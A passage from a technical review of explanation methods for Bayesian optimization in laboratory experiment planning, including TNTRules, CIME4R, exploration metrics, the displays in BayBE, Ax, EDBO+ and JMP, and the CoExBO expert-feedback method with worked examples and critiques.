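The lowest value in the last two columns is 74 and the highest is 86, so the rule is "IF 60–68 °C THEN yield 74–86%". The upper end comes from 68 °C, where the uncertainty is largest, although 64 °C has the best predicted yield.

The predicted means in this group have a variance of 1.6. Suppose the threshold is 5 in the same units (TNTRules rescales the variances to lie between 0 and 1). A fourth point at 72 °C with a predicted yield of 66% would raise the variance to 36, so it would stay out of the group. If the fourth point instead had a predicted yield of 80% and a σ of 10, the variance would fall to 1.2 and the point would join the group, but the rule would become "IF 60–72 °C THEN yield 60–100%".

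The test for this pruning uses only the spread of the predicted means, although Chakraborty and colleagues present the pruning as a way to capture uncertainty. σ affects the groups only through the clustering in step 3, though it also affects the width of the THEN range. Moosbauer and colleagues use σ more directly, by splitting the space into regions with similar patterns of model uncertainty.

Rules with several parameters have another weakness. The IF part sets a separate range for each parameter, so the region it covers is always a box. Suppose the yield is good at high temperature with low catalyst loading, and at low temperature with high loading. A box around both combinations also contains high temperature with high loading, where the reaction may fail. An engineer could keep each parameter within its range and still leave the good region.

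### Ranking the rules

TNTRules scores each rule on four measures:

- Coverage is the share of the search space that the IF part takes up.
- Support is the share of all sampled points that satisfy both the IF part and the THEN part.
- Confidence is support divided by coverage.
- Relevance is the highest log-likelihood that the surrogate gives to any point under the rule.

The ranking score, which the paper calls interestingness, is a weighted sum:

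$$\alpha = 0.2\,\text{Covr} + 0.2\,\text{Supp} + 0.1\,\text{Con} + 0.5\,\text{Rel}$$

Suppose TNTRules sampled 40 temperatures and three of them satisfied the IF part of the example rule. Coverage is 3/40 = 0.075. All three predictions lie within 74–86%, so support is also 0.075 and confidence is 1. With a relevance of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, α is 0.015 + 0.015 + 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.58. With more parameters, the boxes of different groups can overlap, and a rule's confidence drops when points from another group satisfy its IF part but fall outside its THEN range.

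Relevance has half the weight because the other three measures describe the box and do not locate the optimum. Chakraborty and colleagues write that relevance identifies regions where the surrogate is most likely to locate optimal solutions, but the connection is indirect. If the log-likelihood is evaluated at the surrogate's own predicted mean, it equals −0.92 − ln σ, which doesn't depend on the predicted yield. It is −0.92 for σ = 1 and −2.02 for σ = 3. A rule would then score well for covering a thoroughly measured region. Such a region will usually be a good one, because optimizers measure most often near good results.

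The threshold *t*ₛ also has to be chosen for each problem, and it ranged from 0.000002 to 0.1 in the tests on benchmark functions. TNTRules can choose it by using a genetic algorithm to find good trade-offs between support, relevance and the number of rules, then taking the one with the most rules. More rules mean smaller boxes, although the ranking favors larger ones because larger coverage raises α.

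With these weights, a rule that covers almost none of the space cannot score much above 0.6, even with perfect confidence and relevance. In the neural-network tests, Chakraborty and colleagues kept only rules that scored above 0.7. If coverage is the share of the space, as defined, each of those rules must cover more than a quarter of it. With six parameters, a box of that size would span about 79% of each parameter's range, which gives the engineer little guidance. They calculate coverage from an empirical cumulative distribution, so their values may be on a different scale, but anyone using the method should check how wide the remaining boxes are.

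### What the engineer sees

The full list can still be long: for one small neural network, it had 22 rules, each with a range for all six parameters. TNTRules therefore adds a simpler display for a single rule. It runs a sensitivity analysis on the points the rule covers, varying the parameters to find which ones change the predicted result. A graph shows each parameter's effect, and a short instruction lists which parameters to adjust, with their ranges, and which to leave alone. For a reaction, the instruction might read "Tune: temperature, 60–68 °C. Do not tune: stirring speed, solvent volume." Chakraborty and colleagues later used this format in an egg-cooking study with 213 people.

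The laser expert could use such an instruction without knowing anything about Gaussian processes. If she needs a slightly different beam, she can see which controls to try first and how far to turn them. A second rule in the list, for a distant region with a similar predicted result, would give her an alternative if the first region proves impractical.

### Correctness, compactness and completeness

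Chakraborty and colleagues judge the rules by their correctness, compactness and completeness. These are three of the twelve properties of a good explanation listed in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of 361 papers on explaining machine-learning models. Correctness is how faithfully the explanation describes the model, whether or not the model itself is accurate. Compactness is the size of the explanation, and completeness is how much of the model's behaviour it describes.

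For rules, compactness is the number of rules. Correctness becomes a fidelity score. One draws *N* random settings from inside the IF parts and counts how many of the surrogate's predictions fall within the stated THEN range:

$$\bar F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i)$$

where *F* is 1 for a prediction inside the range and 0 otherwise. If 96 of 100 new temperatures between 60 and 68 °C had predicted yields of 74–86%, the example rule would have a fidelity of 0.96.

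A vague rule can have very high fidelity. For example, "IF any temperature THEN yield 0–100%" has a fidelity of 1. The THEN range in TNTRules always contains the predictions it was built from, so fidelity falls only when other points in the box have predictions outside that range. None of the three measures penalizes a wide range. Fidelity is also nearly the same as confidence, but computed on new points, and confidence already helps decide which rules pass the filter.

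Completeness means something different in the TNTRules tests than in the review. It is the number of parameters in the longest rule divided by the number of parameters in the problem, and the ideal is 1. TNTRules gives a range for every parameter in every rule, so it always scores 1. Two competing methods score as high as 4.33 and 2.00 because they repeat the same parameter with several ranges. TNTRules is far from complete by the review's definition, because its filter removed 98.5% of the rules it found on the benchmark functions, and an engineer learns nothing about the regions those rules described.

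### Results against three other methods

The comparison includes RXBO, a general-purpose package called RuleXAI, and a classical decision-rule method from 1997. The first tests used five standard functions with two parameters each. Each cell gives the number of rules and their fidelity to the surrogate:

| Function (number of minima) | TNTRules | RXBO | RuleXAI | Decision rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
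| Booth (1) | 1 / 0.98 | 5 / 0.97 | 12 / 0.42 | 1,000 / 0.92 |
| Matyas (1) | 1 / 0.99 | 6 / 0.97 | 50 / 0.48 | 1,000 / 0.90 |
| Himmelblau (4) | 4 / 0.99 | 25 / 0.94 | 35 / 0.55 | 1,000 / 0.98 |
| Hölder table (4) | 4 / 0.98 | 12 / 0.98 | 55 / 0.41 | 1,000 / 0.77 |
| Cross-in-tray (4) | 4 / 0.99 | 9 / 0.99 | 127 / 0.99 | 1,000 / 0.97 |

TNTRules produced as many rules as there were minima. The decision-rule method produced one rule for each of the 1,000 sampled points, which explains nothing. RXBO's fidelity was already close to that of TNTRules, so TNTRules mainly improves the number of rules. Himmelblau's function was the hardest case for the ranking, which rated the rule there only moderately interesting.

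The second set of tests tuned the training settings of three neural networks: a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a ResNet with six settings each, and an Xception network with eleven. The networks learned to classify images of digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10), or to predict house prices:

| Task | TNTRules | RXBO | RuleXAI | Decision rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 23 / 0.85 | 62 / 0.80 | 42 / 0.01 | 141 / 0.02 |
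| MLP, housing | 22 / 0.82 | 34 / 0.61 | 34 / 0.01 | 154 / 0.01 |
| ResNet, MNIST | 3 / 1.00 | 55 / 0.97 | 117 / 0.86 | 1,000 / 0.93 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 12 / 1.00 | 57 / 0.99 | 106 / 0.72 | 1,000 / 0.98 |
| Xception, MNIST | 4 / 1.00 | 69 / 0.99 | 141 / 0.99 | 56 / 0.98 |
| Xception, CIFAR-10 | 5 / 0.81 | 21 / 0.80 | 130 / 0.14 | 977 / 0.84 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that TNTRules outperforms every other method on all three criteria. It had the fewest rules in every task, but in the last row the decision rules had a higher fidelity, 0.84 against 0.81. That gap is smaller than the reported variation of 0.05 in the TNTRules score, and an engineer would still prefer the five rules from TNTRules to the 977 decision rules.

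### Faithful to the surrogate, or to the machine?

All the fidelity scores in the neural-network tests compare the rules with the surrogate's predictions. Checking the rules against real networks would have required training a network for every test point, which would have taken too much computation. A score of 1.00 therefore shows only that the rules describe the surrogate well.

To justify this shortcut, Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the benchmark tests using 1,000 values of the true functions instead of surrogate predictions. TNTRules again had the fewest rules, and its fidelity was between 0.98 and 1.00. On the cross-in-tray function, it scored 0.98, slightly below the 0.99 of both RXBO and the decision rules. The number of rules also no longer matched the number of minima. TNTRules averaged three rules for Booth and six for Matyas, although each function has only one minimum.

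This repetition never tests rules built from the surrogate on the true function, which is the case that matters to an engineer. One version built and tested the rules on true values, and the other used the surrogate for both.

The surrogates for the ResNet and Xception networks were also fitted to little data, since each optimization ran for only 25 iterations. Far from its data, a Gaussian process predicts values close to its assumed mean, so a surrogate with 25 trials in eleven dimensions may be nearly flat over much of the space. A few rules can summarize a flat surrogate with high fidelity. The four rules with a fidelity of 1.00 for Xception on MNIST may partly reflect the small number of trials.

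Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that rules can describe a poor surrogate accurately and still be of little use. They point out that the THEN ranges would be wide in that case, which could serve as a warning. This is a good reason to show the predicted range next to every tuning instruction.

### Testing the design choices

The weights in the ranking score affect only the order of the rules and which ones pass the filter, but they change the results considerably. Chakraborty and colleagues tried five other sets of weights on the two MLP tasks, and the number of rules rose from 22 or 23 to between 26 and 56. On the housing task, all five sets gave higher fidelity than RXBO's 0.61, though three also gave more rules than RXBO. For the chosen weights, the table for this test swaps the MNIST and housing figures given in the main results, so it is unclear which are right. If the MNIST fidelity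 was 0.82 rather than 0.85, one of the other sets equalled it.

Another test compared 16 ways of clustering on Himmelblau's function. The best combined the joining rule described above with variance pruning and the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the scales of the parameters and the correlations between them. It found all four minima and drew tight boxes around them. Some alternatives gave a high score to only one minimum, and another drew larger boxes. Himmelblau's function is also one of the five benchmark functions, so the benchmark result on it is not an independent check of the chosen clustering method.

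The third test was meant to show that variance pruning separates regions by uncertainty. Chakraborty and colleagues added random noise to some values of a one-variable function and compared variance pruning with the usual pruning by distance. Only variance pruning separated the noisy points from the others. Noise directly increases the variance of the values, so variance pruning should detect it. But in a region without experiments, the predicted mean is usually smooth even though the model's uncertainty, σ, is large, so the variance of the means can be small. The test therefore supports using the method to separate scattered values, but not to identify regions without experiments.

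The paper also warns that this kind of clustering often works poorly with many parameters, and suggests reducing the number of dimensions first or using approximate clustering. Either approach would need its own test, since a rule about a combination of several parameters is harder to act on than a rule about temperature.

### Why the rules do not explain the next proposal

TNTRules takes the search space, the surrogate, the number of samples and two thresholds as inputs, but not the acquisition function. In the earlier example, raising β switched the proposal from candidate A to candidate B without changing the surrogate. A rule list would not have changed either, so it could not explain why the software chose one candidate over the other.

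The list would probably not include a rule for B's region. B had a predicted yield of 66% and a σ of 10, so a rule built around it would have a THEN range of roughly 46–86%. This high uncertainty would give the rule low relevance, and the filter would tend to remove it. Exploratory proposals most need explaining, but they are also the most likely to fall outside the displayed rules. The Shapley method of Rodemann and colleagues covers them because it divides the acquisition score itself.

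One could also build rules from the acquisition score by computing it at every sampled point and grouping the points by score instead of predicted yield. The rules would then show which regions the software currently ranks highest for the next experiment. They would need recomputing after every experiment, because each new result changes the scores.

An optimizer can also use rules to select points. *PromiseTune* (2025), a method for configuring software systems, learns rules during the run, keeps those that pass a test for causal effect, and uses them to direct the search towards promising regions. In a comparison on 12 systems with 30 runs each, it did better than the same optimizer without rules at every budget on seven systems, and on the other five it did worse at no more than one budget. These rules partly explain a proposal because they helped decide where the optimizer looked, but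 they don't explain why it picked one point over another within the same region.

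## Interactive tools for following a campaign

A list of rules or a chart of Shapley values describes a campaign at one moment. A chemist choosing the next batch also wants to see what the team has tried, how the predictions have changed, and how the proposed experiments compare with those the software didn't choose. Many scientists use spreadsheets for this, but spreadsheets can do little more than sort and filter experiments. Humer and colleagues built CIME4R, an open-source program, to show the whole campaign on one screen.

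### A campaign in CIME4R

To use CIME4R, which does not propose experiments itself, the chemist loads a file with one row for every possible experiment, including those nobody has run. Each row holds the settings, the measured yield if there is one, and the model's prediction, uncertainty and acquisition score for every round. It can also hold Shapley values for the predicted yield.

Suppose she opens a campaign with 1,728 possible reactions, which combine 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the metal catalyst and adjust its behaviour), four bases, four solvents, three temperatures and three concentrations. The projection view shows all of them on a flat map, with similar reactions close together where possible. Dots mark the reactions she has filtered for, and hexagons behind them summarize the full set. She can colour the hexagons by predicted yield, uncertainty or acquisition score, and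 move a slider to see how the colours change from round to round.

A table next to the map has a row for each reaction. One column shows the predicted yield over the rounds as a line, with a band for the uncertainty. Acquisition scores and Shapley values appear as strips whose colour changes with each round. To look for combinations of settings that work well, the user can replace the table with a parallel coordinates plot, which has one axis per parameter and one line per reaction. When the user selects a group of reactions, a summary view compares the group's settings with those of the remaining reactions or of a second group.

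The developers were visualization researchers who worked closely with chemists and tested the program throughout development on data from a real campaign. They first tried a continuous heat map but replaced it with the hexagons because the heat map filled the gaps between reactions with calculated values, suggesting smooth changes where there were no data.

### Three case studies

Four experts in reaction optimization, three of whom co-wrote the paper, then used CIME4R independently on two data sets. The results show what people who know the program well can do with it.

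The first case used no optimizer, only 792 measured results for a Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which attaches an amine to an aromatic ring. The results covered three starting materials, three bases, four ligands and 22 additives. Colouring the map by yield showed that the aryl chloride gave lower yields than the bromide and the iodide. Since the chloride may be cheaper or easier to obtain, the chemists looked for conditions that improved its yield. They found one ligand that gave moderately high yields with all three bases. The iodide gave high yields with three ligands, but not with one of the bases. Average yields for each ligand or base would not have shown these combinations.

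In the second case, the chemists reviewed a finished campaign on the 1,728 reactions described above. EDBO, a Bayesian optimizer for chemistry, had run eight rounds of five experiments. After a random first round, it spent three rounds on the best ligand so far. In the next round it tried that ligand once more and tested other ligands with the same base and solvent. One of these, CgMe-PPh, did so well that EDBO used it for the last three rounds and reached a yield of 100%. The final model predicted yields above 90% only with this ligand and two of the solvents, but over a range of temperatures and concentrations. This range gives a chemist alternatives if the best conditions make the product hard to isolate.

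The chemists also tried to explain why EDBO switched to new ligands. The model had predicted a 67% yield for the last experiment with the old ligand, and the measured yield was 77%. The chemists took the improved accuracy and lower uncertainty as signs that EDBO had exploited this area enough to move on. But the 77% result came from the same batch as the new ligands, so EDBO had selected them before this result was available. The acquisition scores from the round before, which were in the file, would have been better evidence because they would have shown how the new ligands compared with the old one when EDBO selected them.

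For the third case, Humer and colleagues stopped the same campaign after the round that found CgMe-PPh and asked the chemists to choose the next five experiments. Experiments combining this ligand with the established base and solvent had the highest acquisition scores, and the chemists chose some of these. They also saw three ligands with high uncertainty because nobody had tried them, and each chemist included at least one, whereas EDBO's own batch included none. All the chemists felt they would have chosen differently without CIME4R, either by intuition alone or by running EDBO's suggestions.

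Humer and colleagues compare the two sets of choices but not the yields those choices would have produced. They could have compared the yields, because Garrido Torres, Lau and colleagues, in *A Multi-Objective Active Learning Platform and Web App for Reaction Optimization* (2022), use measured results for this reaction under all 1,728 conditions. EDBO later reached a 100% yield with CgMe-PPh, so the untested ligands could not have improved the final yield, although one of them might have been a useful alternative.

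CIME4R is also hard to learn. Humer and colleagues say this is probably its greatest limitation, since some users struggled even after seeing examples of every feature.

### How each view can mislead

No flat map can preserve all the distances between reactions with many parameters. Suppose a chemist enters four ligands as plain labels, so that each differs equally from the other three. On a flat map, at most three points can all be the same distance apart. The most even arrangement of four is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides, so the two pairs of ligands at opposite corners will look less alike than the other pairs, for no chemical reason.

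CIME4R offers several projection methods, and the case studies used t-SNE. This method is designed mainly to keep close neighbours together, so the size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters mean little. Users can also give some parameters more weight, which changes which points are neighbours. In the first case study, the map had nine clusters, one for each combination of starting material and base. The projection did not use yields, so the clusters would have looked the same if every yield had been random. In the second case study, the projection also used Shapley values, so two reactions could be close together because their parameters contributed to the model's predictions in similar ways.

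Humer and colleagues mark the average position of each round's experiments on the map. In the second case study, these averages stayed within a small region for three rounds, which they interpret as exploitation. However, five widely scattered experiments can have the same average position as five neighbouring ones, so the table of settings is a safer way to judge whether a round's experiments were close together.

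Averaging the scores in each hexagon can hide single reactions. If nine reactions in a hexagon have an acquisition score of 60 and one has 86, the mean is 62.6, and the hexagon does not stand out even though it contains the optimizer's likely next proposal. Colouring each hexagon by its maximum score avoids this. One of the colour schemes also uses fewer colours for uncertain predictions, so that chemists do not read too much into them. This makes sense for judging yields, but the optimizer still uses those predictions, and its exploratory proposals usually come from regions where predictions are uncertain.

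In the table, the Shapley values for the old ligand turned from positive to negative after EDBO found CgMe-PPh. This was probably because the model now compared the old ligand with a better alternative. The old ligand had not become worse, since it had just given a better yield than predicted.

The summary view can make a parameter look important because of how the optimizer sampled it. EDBO tested its new ligands with only one base and one solvent. That base and solvent would appear prominently in a summary of the best reactions, even though the new ligands might work equally well with others.

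### Measuring a whole run

With a map, the chemist must judge by eye whether a run is exploring. *Building Trust in Black-box Optimization* (Nezami and Anahideh, 2026) proposes 13 numerical measures instead. Their four categories cover single proposals, batches, the progress of the run and the importance of each parameter. Most of the measures need only the settings, the results and a surrogate of any type.

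For a single proposal *z*, one measure is the mean distance from all *n* earlier settings:

$$\text{MDPE}(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z-x_i\rVert$$

Nezami and Anahideh interpret a large mean distance from earlier experiments as exploration and a small one as exploitation. This interpretation can be wrong. Suppose a parameter runs from 0 to 1, with three earlier experiments at 0.1 and one at 0.9. A repeat at 0.9 has a mean distance of 0.6, while a new experiment at 0.5 has a mean distance of 0.4, so the repeat looks more exploratory.

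The average batch distance avoids the problem. For each of the *k* experiments in a batch, it takes the distance to the nearest earlier setting:

$$\text{ABD}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\min_{j}\lVert z_i-x_j\rVert$$

The repeat now contributes 0 and the new experiment contributes 0.4. A batch of five nearly identical new experiments could still score highly, so the framework measures diversity within the batch separately.

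Progress over *T* rounds is the average relative improvement in the best result so far, where *f* is a quantity to minimize:

$$\text{CR}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{f_{t-1}-f_t}{f_{t-1}}$$

If the lowest impurity found falls from 40% to 20%, then to 10%, and then stays there, the relative improvements are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and CR is 0.33. A high CR means that the best result improved quickly. Zero improvement in recent rounds may mean that the search has found the optimum or that it is stuck. Another measure in this category, stability, is the standard deviation of the final results over repeated runs, so a laboratory that runs only one campaign cannot calculate it.

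For the parameters, Nezami and Anahideh separate exploitation from exploration much as ShapleyBO does, but they take the absolute values:

$$|\lambda_j|=|\text{SHAP}_{\mu}(x_j)|,\qquad |\eta_j|=|\text{SHAP}_{\sigma}(x_j)|$$

A large |η| means that parameter *j* strongly affects the uncertainty at the chosen setting. In the earlier worked example, temperature lowered σ by 1 and catalyst loading raised it by 3. The absolute values, 1 and 3, don't show that temperature counted against exploration.

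The framework's measure of the balance between exploration and exploitation has a more serious problem. It adds up the following product over the batch, where the two reference values *r* are worse than any expected value:

$$(r_\mu-\mu(x))\,(r_{\sigma^2}-\sigma^2(x))$$

As published, the product shrinks as uncertainty grows, so it penalizes exploration. The code may reverse the sign of σ², but readers would need to check whether it does before using the formula.

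Nezami and Anahideh tested the measures on benchmark problems, including one in which two robot hands push objects towards a goal. They compared batch versions of two acquisition rules, expected improvement and the confidence bound, and the confidence bound did better on two problems. They attribute its better result on the robot problem to greater exploration in later rounds. On the other problem, expected improvement explored more, and they think this is why it did worse. Both explanations may be right, but the measures describe what each rule did and cannot establish why one did better. An engineer watching a run could not tell from the measures whether a high exploration score was a good or bad sign.

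### What current planning software shows

Preparing a file for CIME4R takes extra work, so many chemists and engineers will rely on the displays in their own planning software. Those displays differ in whether they explain the surrogate, the score or the choice.

BayBE's *Campaigns*, part of the documentation for an open-source package from the German company Merck KGaA, covers parts of all three. For any set of candidates, the software returns the predicted mean and standard deviation, which explain the surrogate, and the acquisition scores of each candidate and of the whole batch. A chemist can recompute the scores with another acquisition function, such as one that uses only the standard deviation. If a proposal ranks much higher under that function, the software probably proposed it because its predicted outcome is uncertain.

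BayBE can optimize the experiments in a batch together, so a batch of three is not necessarily part of the batch of five it would have proposed. The larger batch has more room for risky experiments, since only one has to succeed. Scores for single experiments do not show how each choice depends on the rest of the batch. In the documentation, the developers strongly discourage asking for a large batch and running only some of it, because a chemist may keep a risky experiment and drop the safer ones that justified the risk.

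BayBE's *Insights* describes charts based on Shapley values and two similar methods. In its example, which uses 100 randomly chosen measurements of a reaction, ligands rank as most important, as chemists would expect. Real campaigns often have far fewer results, and the developers warn users to interpret the charts carefully. They suggest recomputing the values on parts of the data to check their consistency. BayBE's source code shows that the charts explain only the predicted mean, so they cannot show that a proposal scored well because its predicted result was uncertain.

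Meta (2025) released version 1.0 of Ax, an open-source platform that thousands of the company's developers use for tasks from tuning AI models to designing hardware. By default, Ax uses a Gaussian process and a form of expected improvement. Its documentation lists plots of the predicted result against one or two parameters, a sensitivity analysis, and a comparison of predictions with measured values. These analyses explain or check the surrogate, but none displays the acquisition score. Ax's log does record whether a proposal came from the model or from the initial space-filling design, and a proposal from the initial design needs no further explanation.

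A caption in Ax's code warns that its importance plot measures sensitivity, so parameters with low importance may still need tuning. An engineer who held those parameters constant could miss a better setting.

EDBO+, the successor to EDBO, has a web application that chemists can use without programming. Garrido Torres and colleagues added displays that show predictions and uncertainties for all conditions and track the expected improvement for each objective. In one campaign that optimized yield and selectivity together, average expected improvement fell to about 1%, which suggested that more experiments would bring little benefit. But EDBO+ ranks candidates by how much a batch should improve the set of best trade-offs, so expected improvement for yield alone can help a chemist decide when to stop but does not explain why the software chose an experiment. ALMOS's *Bayesian Optimization (BO)*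 describes a chemistry package that still uses the EDBO+ engine.

The commercial statistics package JMP shows engineers the score more directly. JMP's *The Bayesian Optimization Report* (2025) describes model diagnostics and interactive plots of the predicted results. In another display, engineers can change the settings and see how the acquisition functions change. They can then add the resulting settings to the next batch.

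| Software | Surrogate | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIME4R | Predictions, uncertainties and Shapley values by round | Score of every candidate by round, if in the file | Sorting by score shows the runners-up |
| BayBE | Mean and uncertainty for any candidate, Shapley values for the mean | Scores for single candidates and batches | User can compare scores; documentation explains batches |
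| Ax | Prediction plots, sensitivity, accuracy checks | No listed analysis | Log names the method behind each proposal |
| EDBO+ | Predictions and uncertainties for all conditions | Expected improvement, which is not the ranking score | No comparison described |
| JMP | Prediction plots and diagnostics | Interactive plot of acquisition functions | User can test and add other settings |

### What to show beside each proposal

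Most of these displays require the chemist to know what to look for. A short panel beside each proposal could give her the main facts at once. For candidate B from the first example, with candidate A as the runner-up and some invented laboratory history, it might look like this:

| Item | Candidate B | What the chemist can question |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 40 °C, 8 mol% | Is the experiment safe and practical? |
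| Nearest experiment | 60 °C, 5 mol%, yield 58% | Do we already know enough about this region? |
| Prediction | 66%, σ = 10 | Does this fit the chemistry? |
| Recent accuracy | 3 of the last 5 results outside the 95% range | Is the model's uncertainty too small? |
| Score | 66 + 2 × 10 = 86 | Is the uncertainty worth a day's work? |
| Runner-up | Candidate A: 78 + 2 × 3 = 84 | Would I prefer A? |
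| What would reverse the choice | β below 1.7, or σ for B below 9 | How firm is the proposal? |
| Other influences | Batch of one, no excluded candidates | Did something besides the score decide? |

The accuracy row matters because every later row depends on the surrogate. If the predictions are well calibrated, about one result in 20 should fall outside the 95% range, so three results outside it in five would be a reason to check the model before discussing its proposal. The chemist can use the reversal row to check whether her own knowledge changes the result. If she estimates that σ is 5 at B, B's score falls to 76 and A has the higher score.

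The last row needs more detail when the software proposes a batch or restricts the candidates. For example, BayBE by default does not repeat earlier recommendations when all parameters have a fixed list of values. The highest-scoring reaction may then be missing from the proposals because the software already recommended it last week, even though nobody ran it.

Software that already computes μ, σ and the acquisition score could fill in most of this panel with little extra work. The weight β is easy to leave out because it is an optimizer setting rather than part of any one experiment. CIME4R's data does not yet include such settings, but Humer and colleagues suggest exporting them in future.

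## Using explanations to choose or overrule a proposal

A chemist who has seen why the software proposed an experiment still has to decide whether to run it. Yu and colleagues describe two options. She can reject the proposal and run something else, or she can pick from several candidates that the software offers. They suggest allowing these choices either in every round or only when the model is very uncertain or several candidates score about equally. *BO-Muse* (2023) avoids choosing between the expert and the software by including one experiment recommended by each in every batch, so every round requires two experiments.

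### An ordinary candidate and the expert's candidate

CoExBO, the battery-design system mentioned earlier, asks the expert to choose between two candidates. Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024), in *Looping in the Human*, argue that people are better at comparing two options than at putting a number on one. A chemist may also know things about a material that the model's few parameters leave out, without being able to write them down as a formula. The procedure is:

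1. Before the first round, the software shows the expert random pairs of settings and asks which of the two is more likely to be the best. Adachi and colleagues used 100 pairs.
2. A Gaussian process learns from the answers how likely the expert is to prefer one setting to another. Averaging over all possible rivals gives each setting a preference score, which has its own uncertainty.
3. The software rescales this score to the units of the measured result and combines it with the surrogate's prediction.
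4. It proposes two settings. The ordinary candidate has the highest confidence bound under the surrogate alone, and the expert's candidate has the highest confidence bound under the combined prediction.
5. It shows Shapley values for both candidates, with maps of the surrogate and of the preference score.
6. The expert picks one candidate and the laboratory runs it. Her choice joins the earlier comparisons.
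7. The software refits the surrogate and tells her how likely it is that she picked the better candidate.

The combined prediction in step 3 is a weighted average of the surrogate's mean μ and the preference score *m*:

$$\mu_c=(1-w)\,\mu+w\,m,\qquad \sigma_c^2=(1-w)\,\sigma^2,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2+\gamma t^2\sigma^2}$$

Here *s* is the uncertainty of the preference score, *t* is the round number, and γ is a constant that Adachi and colleagues set to 0.01. The weight *w* on the expert's opinion is large where the surrogate is uncertain and her comparisons give a clear answer. The term γ*t*² reduces that weight as the campaign goes on.

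Take candidates A (μ = 78, σ = 3) and B (μ = 66, σ = 10) from the first example, with a score of μ + 2σ. The chemist thinks B is a poor idea, and her comparisons translate into a yield of 50% for B and 78% for A, with *s* = 5 for both. If the surrogate's predictions never changed, the scores would develop like this:

| Round | Weight of her opinion at B | Combined μ and σ for B | Score of B | Score of A |
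|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 55.3 and 5.8 | 66.9 | 83.2 |
| 20 | 19% | 63.0 and 9.0 | 80.9 | 83.6 |
| 40 | 6% | 65.1 and 9.7 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| Surrogate alone | 0% | 66.0 and 10.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |

In rounds 5 and 20, she could choose between the ordinary candidate, B, and her own, A. By round 40, both would be B. Her opinion also lowers the uncertainty. In round 5, the combined σ at B is 5.8 instead of 10, although nobody has run an experiment there. The method counts an opinion as evidence, so it explores less wherever she has a clear view.

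Running the experiment corrects a wrong opinion much faster than waiting does. If she insists on a poor setting and the measurement brings σ there down to 1, the weight of her opinion at that setting drops to about 4%, even in round 5.

### What the explanations and the feedback cover

The bar charts for both candidates explain the ordinary confidence bound. For the expert's candidate, they show how ordinary Bayesian optimization would rate it, not why the software proposed it. The software proposed it partly because of the preference score, which appears only on the maps. These maps cover the two parameters with the largest Shapley values, so they may not show the expert's opinion about a third parameter.

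In one example from the battery tests, the ordinary candidate had the higher total score, but the chart for the expert's candidate showed a larger contribution from the lithium salt. Adachi and colleagues point out that this fits chemical knowledge. That agreement is weak evidence for the candidate, because the expert's own comparisons helped to select it and its explanation is therefore likely to look sensible to her.

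The feedback in step 7 has a different weakness. The laboratory never runs the candidate the expert rejected, so the software compares a measurement of the chosen candidate with a prediction for the rejected one. Suppose A and B are independent and repeat measurements scatter by 2 points. If the chemist runs A and gets 79%, the software calculates a probability of about 89% that she chose correctly, up from 87% before the experiment.

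Now suppose she runs B because little is known about that region, and gets 66%, as predicted. The experiment cuts σ at B from 10 to about 2, but the software would calculate only about a 0.2% probability that she chose correctly. The feedback is based only on which candidate gives the better result, so any experiment she runs for information gets a lower score. In the dialogue that Adachi and colleagues use to illustrate the system, the user gives that same reason for a choice.

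### What the no-harm guarantee promises

Adachi and colleagues prove what they call a no-harm guarantee, measuring harm by regret, the gap between the best possible result and the result at the candidate. The proof relies on the weight *w*, which can never exceed 1/(1 + γ*t*²). As the rounds go on, this limit tends to zero and the combined score approaches the ordinary one. The two candidates then coincide, so the expert's choice between them no longer matters. Even deliberately bad advice therefore does not change, in the long run, the worst-case rate of progress that Srinivas and colleagues proved for the confidence bound.

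The proof assumes that the set of possible settings is finite and that the true result lies within the surrogate's confidence band at every one of them. A surrogate whose predictions regularly miss by more than their stated uncertainty breaks the second assumption, whatever the expert does.

For good advice, the paper states the stronger result that regret is lower at the expert's candidate than at the ordinary one. The proof divides an upper limit on one regret by an upper limit on the other, which does not bound the ratio of the regrets themselves. If the limits were 10 points for the expert's candidate and 20 for the ordinary one, the actual regrets could still be 8 and 2. The result is better read as a comparison of worst cases.

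The main problem for a laboratory is that the decay is slow. With γ = 0.01, an opinion can have up to 50% of the weight in round 10, 20% in round 20, 6% in round 40 and 1% in round 100. A campaign of 20 experiments would end while a bad opinion could still have 20% of the weight, and the laboratory could not recover the experiments it had already used on that opinion. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, whose system HL-MBO adopts the same decay, state that "no-harm" refers to this asymptotic behaviour. A larger γ would make bad advice fade faster, but good advice would fade just as quickly, because the decay depends on the round number and not on whether the expert has been right.

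Adachi and colleagues also tested the effect of bad advice by reversing a simulated expert's answers on a four-parameter test function. After 100 rounds, the difference from ordinary Bayesian optimization was within the standard error. By then the advice had almost no weight, so the test is weak evidence of how bad advice would affect a campaign of 20 rounds.

With a mostly reliable simulated expert, CoExBO did better than the alternatives on four functions with many local optima, but had no clear advantage on a fifth with a single optimum. This makes sense, since an expert who can rule out a misleading peak saves more experiments when there are many such peaks.

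### Four battery researchers

In the tests with people, four battery researchers looked for the electrolyte mixture with the highest ionic conductivity, a measure of how easily ions move through it. They could adjust the concentration of the lithium salt and two solvent ratios. They worked on a well-known mixture based on ethylene carbonate and on one that used methyl acetate instead, which none of them had worked with before. Adachi and colleagues simulated the experiments by fitting curves to published measurements and adding random noise to the values.

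In both systems, CoExBO reached high conductivities faster than eight alternatives, including ordinary Bayesian optimization, manual search and CoExBO without explanations. The four researchers who took part also picked the better candidate more often when they saw explanations. Adachi and colleagues show this accuracy only in charts, on a scale marked from 40% to 80%, where guessing would score 50%, and they give no exact values or significance test. With so few participants, one unusually good or careless person could account for much of any difference.

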